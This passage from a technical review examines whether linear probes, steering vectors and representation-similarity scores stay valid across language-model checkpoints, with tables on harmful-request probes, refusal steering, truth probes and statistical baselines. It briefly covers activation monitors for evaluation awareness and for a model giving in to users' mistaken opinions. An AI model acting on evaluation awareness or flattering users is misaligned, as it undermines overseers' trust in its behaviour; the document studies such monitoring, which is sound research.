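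Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts under distillation. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way as the safety direction, using labels such as whether a prompt began with "How" or was longer than the median. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every model family. A rotation of 30 to 35 degrees is therefore weak evidence that distillation changed how these models represent harm in particular.

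A probe could also transfer because it detects certain words, which are the same whichever model processes them. Tsatsos therefore trained a classifier on the text alone. On XSTest its best AUC was 0.728, well below the base probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts were written to sound harmful, it scored 0.640, while the four probes scored from 0.669 (Llama) to 0.840. Because Llama's probe scored so close to the text classifier, its successful transfer on those prompts is weak evidence that Llama's successors preserved anything beyond a response to wording.

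AUC also doesn't measure changes in the overall level of the scores. If every prompt's score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more prompts cross a fixed threshold. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Someone who reuses a probe as a filter has to set its threshold again, even if its AUC hasn't changed.

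### Why a rotated direction can leave a probe intact

A probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along w. Any movement perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose the mean activations for safe and unsafe prompts differ by (2, 0), and the prompts in each class have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe with w = (1, 0) then separates the mean scores by d = 2 standard deviations. Its AUC is

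AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the AUC is 0.92. Training can rotate the difference between the means by 30 degrees in several ways, including these two:

| Difference between means | Frozen probe's d | Frozen probe's AUC | New probe's d | New probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), before training | 2 | 0.92 | | |
| (1.73, 1), turned without changing length | 1.73 | 0.89 | 2 | 0.92 |
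| (2, 1.15), with a perpendicular part added | 2 | 0.92 | 2.31 | 0.95 |

Rotating the difference lowers the frozen probe's AUC by only 0.03, and adding a perpendicular component does not change it. In both cases, the frozen probe's separation is cos 30°, or 87%, of the new probe's. Tsatsos shows that if both classes are equally spread in every direction, this ratio is cos θ for any angle θ.

For the distilled models, the rule predicts shares of 82% to 86%, but the measured shares were higher, at 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests this is because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights. Uneven spread would also raise the share. For example, if the second direction in the last row of the table had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the new probe's d would be only 2.04, and the frozen probe would keep 98% of it. For the instruction-tuned models, the measured shares were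 above the prediction in two families and below it in the other two.

A few very large coordinates in the residual stream can also dominate the cosine and make the measured angle unreliable. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine between the raw safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave a stable value of about 0.82.

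### When frozen probes lose accuracy

Frozen probes lose more accuracy after some kinds of training than others. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning made frozen probes less accurate, especially when the probes detected private information and the training targeted privacy. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models usually still represented the information, but along a different direction. A probe for refusal and compliance lost comparatively little accuracy after safety training.

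*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a frozen probe and a probe refitted at each checkpoint through reinforcement learning with GRPO on a coding reward. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probe's score fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the drop. According to the paper, the gap between the two probes doesn't separate the effect of rotation from that of lost information.

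Testing whether a probe still works on a later checkpoint requires a frozen probe, not a refitted one. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public GRPO-trained version. The directions that separated reasoning problems from factual questions had an average cosine of only 0.45 between the two models, yet probes fitted separately on each model reached an AUC of 1.00. These AUCs show that each model separates the two groups, but not that the same probe would work on both. The task was also easy, since a classifier using only word counts had an AUC of 0.99.

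A probe direction may change mostly at one stage of a training pipeline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, across the Olmo checkpoints. The directions from the SFT, DPO and final Think checkpoints had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, which means they were less than 4 degrees apart. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with them at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. This fits the weight measurements for Olmo 3, in which SFT caused by far the largest change of any post-training stage.

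A frozen probe may also score worse because the model's beliefs have changed. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents designed to give it unusual habits. The documents mentioned invented companies and products, and the training also made the model more willing to treat unrelated made-up things as real. They tested a truth probe from the unmodified model on statements about real and fictional things.

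| Version of Qwen3-14B | Gap in stated belief between real and made-up things | Frozen probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87 points | 0.84 |
| Update trained on the base model, then added to the post-trained one | 70 points | 0.75 |
| Post-trained model trained directly on the documents | 31 points | 0.65 |

The probe's accuracy fell along with the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. If a probe detects what the model represents as true, its accuracy against the facts should fall when the model becomes less accurate. Researchers can check for this by asking the model directly and comparing the probe's scores with both the model's answers and the facts.

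### Probes moved between model families

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. The models don't share coordinates, so they ran 600 neutral sentences through each pair of models and fitted a Procrustes rotation between the two sets of activations. They then applied the rotation to the probe and tested the rotated probe without using any labels from the receiving model.

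The table shows results for the simplest kind of probe, the difference between the two class means. The last column is the transferred probe's AUC minus 0.5, divided by the AUC minus 0.5 of the receiving model's own probe.

| Property | Receiving model's own probe | Transferred probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (XSTest) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 99% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 95% |
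| Truth of a statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 86% |
| Whether the model gives in to the user's opinion | 0.78 | 0.71 | about 75% |

If a probe keeps most of its accuracy when moved between models that different companies trained separately, successful transfer between checkpoints of one model is weak evidence that training preserved a particular mechanism. The models may have learned similar representations from similar data. Transfer without a fitted rotation shows more specifically that the later checkpoint still uses the same coordinates.

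Alpman and Altun compared six maps between two models and found that probes transferred best with the least accurate one, a rotation. On the neutral sentences, activations mapped by the rotation had an average cosine of 0.60 with the real ones, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the five more flexible maps. Across four tasks, probes moved with the rotation had a median AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the other maps. Using 20,000 sentences instead of 600 did not change the order.

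The flexible maps do worse because they are fitted to neutral text. Ridge regression, for example, multiplies each direction by roughly

s² / (s² + λ),

where s² is the direction's variance on that text and λ is a penalty on large weights. With λ = 10, a direction with a variance of 100 keeps 91% of its strength, while one with a variance of 1 keeps only 9%. This improves the average fit because weak directions are hard to predict, but a probe may depend on them. In the experiments, the strongest quarter of the directions held 97% of the variance in the neutral text, yet 40% of the MATH-500 probe's squared weights lay outside them. A rotation treats all directions alike.

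In an extreme case from the same work, the transferred probe kept 95% of the above-chance AUC on MATH-500, although its cosine with the receiving model's own probe was only about 0.13, an angle of 83 degrees. This can happen when activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose they vary along two directions with variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 99/101, or about 0.98. The cosine between two models' probes therefore can't replace testing one model's probe on the other model.

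Logistic probes lost more performance than mean-difference probes when transferred on several tasks. Logistic probes give more weight to low-variance directions, which improves accuracy on the earlier checkpoint but doesn't carry over well to the later one. On TruthfulQA, the last part of the shift from a fitted probe to a plain difference of means lowered the within-model AUC from 0.93 to 0.87 and raised the transferred AUC from 0.81 to 0.82. Tuning a probe for accuracy on the earlier checkpoint may therefore make it less reusable.

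#### Labels about the prompt and about the model

Whether a request is harmful depends only on the prompt, so that label is the same for every model, while whether a model will give in to a user's mistaken opinion depends on the model. For labels that depend on the model, logistic probes had an AUC of 0.82 on the model they were trained on and 0.62 after transfer. AUC fell less for mean-difference probes, as the table shows.

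Part of the loss comes from the labels. Two models often give in to the user on different prompts, so even a probe that perfectly predicts the first model's behavior will make mistakes about the second. On the prompts where the user's opinion was wrong for both models, Alpman and Altun attributed 98% of the mean-difference probe's loss to disagreement between the models' labels. But over all 300 prompts, 69% of the loss came from the direction itself. The test covers only 32 claims and four models.

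The same problem can arise between checkpoints if post-training changes the behavior that the labels describe. Researchers should relabel the examples according to the later checkpoint's behavior before testing the old probe.

Some probes that predict a model's performance still work on later checkpoints in the same lineage. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes at several points in pretraining to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On later checkpoints of Apertus-8B, the probes had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.77. The paper attributes such results to an invariant property of the architecture. A simpler explanation is that hard questions tend to stay hard, so the label depends largely on the prompt. The AUC of a different kind of probe, which used LoRA, fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

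### Steering with directions for truth and refusal

Alpman and Altun studied only reading because their preliminary attempts to write rotated activations or weights back into a model had failed their preset criteria. Reusing a steering vector on another checkpoint of the same model doesn't need a rotation, and Du and colleagues found that it works well for truthfulness.

They computed a truthfulness direction in Llama-3.1-8B and used it both to classify statements and to steer the instruction-tuned model between the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE". The steering effect is the share of the possible change that the vector achieves. If P is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over false statements before steering, and P̃ is the average afterwards, the effect is

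(P̃ − P) / (1 − P).

Moving the average from −0.8 to 0.82 would give an effect of 1.62 / 1.8 = 0.90. For true statements, the target is −1 instead of 1. Each row of the table uses a direction taken from the other five topics.

| Topic | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
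| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction worked about as well as the model's own for both purposes, and it gave similar results on an SFT model and on the Mistral family. This is strong evidence that the direction persists, because the later layers could still use it. But the directions came from the last token before the answer, after examples in the same format, so they may partly represent the coming word "TRUE" instead of the truth of the statement. Steering a model that answers in some other way would help distinguish the two.

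For refusal, however, Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the post-trained models. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each Llama model refused when steered toward refusal.

| Source of the direction | Base model | SFT model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
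| SFT model | | 100% | 98% |
| Instruction-tuned model | | | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to post-trained models. They cite Kissane and colleagues as showing that a direction from an instruction-tuned model does work on its base model. The 85% for the SFT model is an exception to the poor transfer from base models, although the base direction had no measurable effect on the SFT model's responses to harmful requests.

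The Allen Institute for AI made the SFT model and Meta made the instruction-tuned model, both from the same base model, so they are not successive stages of one pipeline. The SFT model's refusal direction still worked almost as well in Meta's model as that model's own direction. The two training processes seem to have produced similar representations of refusal, perhaps because the base model already had most of what was needed.

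The refusal result also differs from the probe result for the same pair of models. On Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, Tsatsos's harmful-request probe transferred with an AUC of 0.925, and the safety direction rotated by only 24 degrees. Instruction tuning could change which direction triggers a refusal while preserving how the model recognizes harmful requests. But the studies also used different prompts and formats, and Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position separately for each refusal direction. Directions from different layers could have a low cosine similarity even if training had changed little.

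### Reasoning vectors within a model family

Researchers can also train steering vectors directly. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze all of a model's weights and used RLVR to train one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these vectors averaged 42.9% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for training all the weights.

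They then applied each set of vectors to related models and measured the gain as a share of the gain from each model's own vectors. If a model's own vectors raise its score from 20% to 40% and borrowed vectors raise it to 31%, the share is 0.55. A negative share means the borrowed vectors lowered the model's score.

| Receiving model | Vectors from base model | Vectors from instruction-tuned model | Vectors from math model |
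|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 0.36 | 0.21 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.55 | | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 0.32 | 0.05 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | | 0.28 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | | |

Vectors moved from a base model to its instruction-tuned version kept 55% to 94% of the gain, while those moved the other way kept 28% to 38%. Refusal shows the opposite pattern. However, these shares depend on how much each model can gain from its own vectors, so a small improvement can be a large share in a model with little room to improve.

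A steering vector can raise mathematics scores largely by changing the first word of the answer. Sinii and colleagues found this with a vector added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. No later layer processes such a vector, so it can only make certain output tokens more likely, and this one mainly promoted the word "To" at the start of the answer. On its own, it doubled the average score, from 14.3% to 29.4%. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters as much. Sinii and colleagues also infer that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions behind better mathematics performance. But if part of a transferred gain comes from a better opening word, the transfer is weak evidence that the receiving model reasons in the same way.

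Shorter answers could explain some of the gains in another study, *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026). They extracted a vector for reflection (pausing to check or reconsider) from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used it to reduce reflection in that model and in two other reasoning models with the same architecture.

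| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Average words, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.8% | 78.4% | 1,547 and 1,008 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 66.2% | 81.6% | 1,660 and 1,147 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 72.6% | 81.2% | 1,323 and 1,016 |

The vector clearly reduced reflection in all three models, so their later layers respond to it similarly. But every answer had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and a model that reflects less is more likely to finish within it. This could raise accuracy even if the model's reasoning were no better. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show how much of the accuracy gain remained.

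### A base-model direction that triggers backtracking

Reasoning models often stop in the middle of a solution, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates where this backtracking comes from in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it.

They had the distilled model write 300 reasoning traces, marked where it backtracked, and then ran both models over the same traces. For each model, they computed the mean activation at layer 10 from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall mean. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

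| | Added to the base model | Added to the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the base model | No backtracking | Backtracking |
| Vector from the distilled model | No backtracking | Backtracking |

In the distilled model, the base model's vector induced backtracking about as well as the distilled model's own vector. Ward and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning traces repurposed a direction that the base model already had. Neither vector induced backtracking in the base model, which suggests that distillation changed how later layers respond to the direction.

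The vector doesn't work by directly promoting the word "wait". When the researchers multiplied it by the output matrix, which converts the final activation into logits, the resulting logits were not higher for words linked to backtracking. Vectors for other parts of a solution, such as setting up the problem or making a deduction, had much less effect.

Although the direction is useful for steering, it is a poor probe for backtracking. It is present in the distilled model's activations throughout the text, often with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several inputs that together trigger backtracking. Their evidence comes from a single pair of models. The base model's vector also comes from text that the base model didn't write, so the experiment doesn't show whether the base model uses the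 direction in its own writing.

### Controls and failed transfers

Adding any sufficiently large vector disturbs a model, and the disturbance can look like an effect specific to that vector. Ward and colleagues found that Gaussian noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though less often than the backtracking vector did. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model toward or away from a category labeled "social" in its outputs. A random direction lowered the category's share by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 points at twice that strength. At the lower strength, the share was 23.7 points higher with the probe's direction than with the random direction, and 17.8 points lower with the negative of the probe's direction than with the random direction.

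That study used a single random direction, which it describes as a limited control. A steering vector no better than random would beat one random vector half the time, but it would beat all of 19 random vectors only 5% of the time. Even 19 random vectors are an easy comparison, because random vectors rarely resemble real differences between activations. A stricter control is a vector computed in the same way for an unrelated property, like Ward and colleagues' vectors for deduction and problem setup.

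A steering vector can fail to transfer for several reasons. If a vector computed from the later checkpoint works there but the earlier checkpoint's vector doesn't, the effective direction has probably changed. If neither works, the later checkpoint may have lost the behavior, or no single direction may control it. The steering strength could also be wrong, since post-training can change the size of the activations, so researchers should try a range of strengths before concluding that a vector has no effect. Ward and colleagues' vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

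The vector may also be a poor estimate. Researchers often find examples of reflection by searching for words such as "wait" and "verify". Zhuang and colleagues had the model continue ten times from just before each of 541 such examples. At 93.3% of them, it did not reliably reflect again, and on average it did so in only about a sixth of its attempts. Using only the reliable examples improved the vector's results in all three models. A noisy vector could fail on a later checkpoint even if training hadn't changed the underlying direction, so researchers should first confirm that it works well on the checkpoint it came from. They can't do this for a behavior like backtracking, which the base model doesn't show, so a failure there is harder to interpret.

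## Baselines for judging whether a change is large

A CKA of 0.80 between two checkpoints can mean that post-training changed a layer moderately or that the two sets of activations are completely unrelated, depending on the number of inputs and the width of the layer. To interpret a score, researchers need a null baseline, and different baselines answer different questions:

- The independence baseline is the score that two unrelated sets of activations would get. It tests whether the checkpoints are related at all.
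- The repeat-run baseline is the difference between two runs of the same training with different random seeds. It tests whether a stage changed the model by more than chance variation in training.
- The random-change baseline is the effect of a random change of the same size. It tests whether there is anything special about the change that training made.

### Why unrelated activations can have a high CKA

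Suppose X and Y each contain activations for n inputs and d neurons, and every entry is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Their CKA, ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), is above 0 even though X and Y are unrelated.

Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n random products, so its average square is n. There are d² entries, which gives ‖XᵀY‖² ≈ d²n. The off-diagonal entries of XᵀX behave in the same way and also add about d²n. Each of its d diagonal entries is a sum of n squares, or about n, so together they add dn². The same holds for YᵀY, so

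CKA ≈ d²n / (dn² + d²n) = d / (n + d).

With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.80. With 50,000 inputs it is 0.08, and getting it down to 0.05 takes about 78,000.

Real activations vary more along some directions than others, which lowers the bias. The d in the formula then becomes the effective number of dimensions, which was only 3.9 in the earlier example with one large direction and 99 small ones. With 1,000 inputs, that would give a floor of 0.004. Computing the floor therefore requires the activations, not just the layer's width.

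*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that width also inflates the CKA of activations that really are similar. In the random example, with 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for unrelated activations. The neighbor overlap expected by chance is much lower and doesn't depend on width. For k neighbors and n inputs it is k / (n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbors and 1,000 inputs.

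*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) reports the bias in real data. It compares image classifiers with magnetic recordings of people's brains made while they viewed the same images. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images left ordinary CKA just as high.

Brain researchers also face the opposite bias. Kang and colleagues showed that recording only a few of a brain region's neurons makes CKA too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, 2025) corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons. Researchers comparing two checkpoints can record every neuron, so they only need to correct for the sampling of inputs.

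### Debiased CKA and permutation calibration

The upward bias comes from comparing each input with itself. CKA multiplies XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry, and their diagonal entries are squared lengths, which are large and positive in any model. In the random example, the n diagonal products add up to about nd², which is the whole numerator.

Debiased CKA sets both diagonals to zero. If K and L are the resulting matrices, kᵢ and lᵢ are their row sums, and S(K) and S(L) are the sums of all their entries, it uses

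H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + S(K)S(L) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

and divides H(K, L) by √(H(K, K) H(L, L)). The last two terms in the brackets do the centering. The result can be slightly negative for unrelated activations.

The CKA estimate is biased even though it is a ratio of unbiased H estimates. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that CKA has no unbiased estimator. A related squared distance has one, but this distance isn't normalized, so it also changes when post-training makes all the activations larger.

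Gröger and colleagues' method works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score s for the real data.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input's activations in one model line up with a different input's in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the real and shuffled scores in order and find the threshold τ at the 95th percentile. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
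4. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (1 + the number of shuffles).
5. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the calibrated score is about (0.853 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.25. The correction is less accurate if one checkpoint's variance is more concentrated than the other's.

Shuffling assumes that the rows are interchangeable, but tokens from the same text are not. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve groups of related rows. For language models, researchers can shuffle whole texts of equal length. First tokens then stay paired with first tokens, so the baseline includes any similarity due only to position, such as that caused by a massive activation at the start of each text.

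### Picking the best layer

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If their scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, even for unrelated models. Scores from neighboring layers are correlated, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

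Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the highest score for each shuffle, and compare the real maximum with those scores.

Successive checkpoints have matching layers, so there is usually no need to search for the best pair. But reporting the layer that changed most still selects one layer from many, so its baseline should be the most changed layer between two repeats of the training, not the average layer.

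### Why showing that two checkpoints are related says little

Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. Before calibration, more capable language models seemed more similar to image models. After calibration, the correlation between capability and similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with linear CKA, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 when it was measured with neighbor overlap.

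Even so, all 204 pairs were more similar than chance at the 5% level, and most had the lowest p-value possible with 500 shuffles. If a language model and an image model pass this test, a base model and its post-trained version will almost certainly pass too. A failure would more likely be due to a bug, such as rows in the wrong order.

A more useful floor is the similarity score between the earlier checkpoint and a separately trained model with the same architecture when both process the same texts. This floor includes the similarity that comes from the texts themselves, which shuffling removes.

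### How much repeated runs differ

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an apparent training effect is variation between runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on function calling, which requires writing a correct call to a piece of software, and repeated each kind of training with different random seeds.

They compared the models using fixed feature dictionaries at layers 14 and 22. For each model, they scored every pair of features, one from each layer, by how strongly the two fired together at the ends of 500 texts, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs as edges. The distance between two models is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their edges. The last column of the table gives the number of runs that were further from the starting model than any two repeats were from each other.

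| Training | Distance between repeats | Distance from starting model | Runs beyond all repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
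| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT replaced about 300 of Qwen's 10,000 edges, but two SFT runs differed from each other by about 180 edges. Someone with only one run might attribute all 300 to SFT. The GRPO runs differed in length and one used a different reward, so the baseline from comparing them includes more than the effect of the seed.

Differences in how the measurements are made can add as much variation as repeating the training. In an earlier analysis, Chen and colleagues found 0, 2 and then 4 DPO runs beyond the range of the repeats as training got longer, which looked like a growing effect. But they had built some of the graphs on a different type of GPU, which alone shifted the overlap by about as much as repeating the training did. When they used one type of GPU for all the graphs, the counts were 3, 1 and 3.

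Comparison with the base model also ruled out an apparent effect of reinforcement learning. In the GRPO model's graph, a few features received a far larger share of the connection weight than chance would predict. The base model's graph was just as concentrated, with 42.7% of the weight going to the top 1% of features.

Other studies report repeat-run variation for different measures:

- *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model three times on each of two datasets and measured a shift in how it represented social groups. The average shifts were 0.270 and −0.112, with standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.024 across seeds, so the datasets differed by far more than the seeds.
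- Shiromani's repeats of a released DPO stage closely matched the original, but in smaller training runs, leverage at a given displacement varied by up to 48% of its average between seeds.
- *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models with three seeds for 10 billion tokens. The pattern of CKA scores between layers had a correlation above 0.99 across seeds.
- *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) repeated a method for finding circuits three times on fixed models. The standard deviation of its main score was at most 0.031 for nine of 12 combinations of task and model. On a set of hard science questions it was 0.426, and the main run scored 2.99 although the average was 2.50.

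A repeat-run baseline applies only to the stage and measure it came from. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the outputs of models pretrained with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly became more alike again. The smaller models never completed the last phase. Repeat runs should therefore stop at the same training step as the checkpoint under study.

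*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a single weight near the start of training was enough to make two otherwise identical runs end at different solutions. Pretrained networks were much more stable, but for some language models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. The distance between two fine-tuned language models' weights had little or no correlation with how much the loss rose along the straight line between them. A small difference between repeated runs on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee a small difference on another.

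### What a few repeats can establish

Chen and colleagues describe the SFT result as 17.8 standard deviations from the average repeat, but they warn against reading this as a tiny p-value. If SFT did nothing beyond run-to-run variation, the starting model would look like one more run. With four repeats, any of the five models could then have been the odd one out, so the p-value can't be below 1/5. In general, k repeats can establish at best

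p ≤ 1 / (k + 1),

however large the effect is. Reaching 5% takes 19 repeats. Chen and colleagues later ran SFT 20 times, and all 20 runs were beyond the repeats, which gives 1/21.

Comparing two kinds of training takes fewer runs. Four SFT runs were all farther from the starting model than any of four DPO runs with the same number of steps. If the eight runs were interchangeable, the probability of the two groups separating completely would be only 1/35. However, the SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, so the difference may not be due to the training objective.

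A stage can also fail the repeat-run test even if it has a consistent effect. Suppose each run's change has a shared part of length a and a perpendicular random part of length b. Each run then ends √(a² + b²) from the starting model, and two runs end √2 × b apart, so the stage passes only if a is larger than b. With a = 3 and b = 4, the distances are 5 and 5.7, so the stage fails even though the shared part makes up 36% of the squared change.

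The dot product of two runs' changes averages a², so researchers can use it to estimate the shared part more directly. A similar calculation works for Chen and colleagues' edges. If each run replaces r edges and two runs differ by m edges, they share about r − m/2 of those replacements. The shared replacements make up about 70% of the total for SFT and about half for DPO and GRPO. Some of this overlap must come from edges near the cutoff, which almost any training could push in or out. Still, the DPO and GRPO results are not evidence that those methods had no consistent effect, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that they are.

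### When only one run is available

Most developers release only one run of each stage, but a related run can sometimes serve as a rough substitute for a second. For Tülu 3, two reinforcement learning runs, one with PPO and one with GRPO, started from the same DPO checkpoint. Chen and colleagues found an edge overlap of 0.903 between the two runs, compared with 0.958 and 0.906 between the DPO checkpoint and each run. Reinforcement learning therefore changed the graph no more than the two runs differed from each other. The SFT and DPO stages changed it much more, with overlaps of 0.669 and 0.796. However, a comparison against a single pair of runs cannot give a p-value below 1/3.

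Neighboring checkpoints of one run can also substitute for independent repeats. If the last 100 steps of a stage changed a score almost as much as the whole stage did, the score probably reflects short-term fluctuation. But neighboring checkpoints share a seed and most of their training data, so they usually differ less than independent repeats would.

Resampling the inputs measures only the uncertainty from the choice of texts. The bootstrap does this by drawing inputs at random with replacement and recomputing the score many times. Xiong and colleagues recommend it for their distance but warn that it is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero. For CKA, drawing with replacement also brings back the bias from self-comparison, because the same text can appear in two rows. Random subsets without repeated texts avoid this bias.

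### Random changes of the same size

Leverage compares a weight update with random updates of the same size. Researchers can make a similar comparison for activations by adding random vectors to those of the earlier checkpoint, but the result depends heavily on the kind of noise. The table uses the example in which one direction has variance 100 and 99 directions have variance 1. In each row, the random change has half the norm of the activations.

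| Distribution of the random change | CKA with the original activations |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all 100 directions | 0.99 |
| In proportion to the activations' variance | 0.80 |
| Entirely in the large direction | 0.67 |

If training made a change of this size and CKA was 0.90, the change would look large compared with evenly spread noise and small compared with noise that matched the activations' variance. The matched noise is usually the fairer comparison. A stricter control gives each input the change that training made to a different input. This preserves the size and direction of the changes and removes only their connection to the inputs.

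For features, the control should be other features that fire as often and as strongly. Chen and colleagues corrupted the layer-14 features that were specific to the SFT model's graph. This changed the model's output more than corrupting random features that fired equally often, by a factor of 12 on average and 3.5 by the median. However, the effect of the SFT-specific features, relative to that of features specific to the base model's graph, was smaller in the SFT model than in the base model. The SFT-specific features were important, but this test gave no evidence that SFT had made them more important.

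For circuits, the expected overlap between two random lists of ten heads is close to zero, so it is an easy baseline to beat. If only 40 heads matter for almost any task and both lists are drawn at random from those 40, the expected number of shared heads rises from 0.15 to 2.5, but the probability of sharing eight or more is still only about 1 in 43,000. Researchers can avoid guessing the number 40 by comparing the earlier checkpoint's circuit for one task with the later checkpoint's circuit for another. The overlap between the two checkpoints' circuits for the same task should be clearly higher than this cross-task overlap.

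### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher compares layer 16 of a base model with the same layer after SFT, using the last token of each of 2,000 texts. CKA is 0.93, and the threshold from 200 shuffles is 0.30, so the calibrated score is (0.93 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.90. The researcher also runs SFT three more times, for four runs in total, and calculates the other baselines.

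| Comparison | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|
| Base model and a separately trained model (floor) | 0.50 |
| Base model and each of the four SFT runs | 0.89–0.91, average 0.90 |
| Base model with and without random noise of the same size and matching variance | 0.93 |
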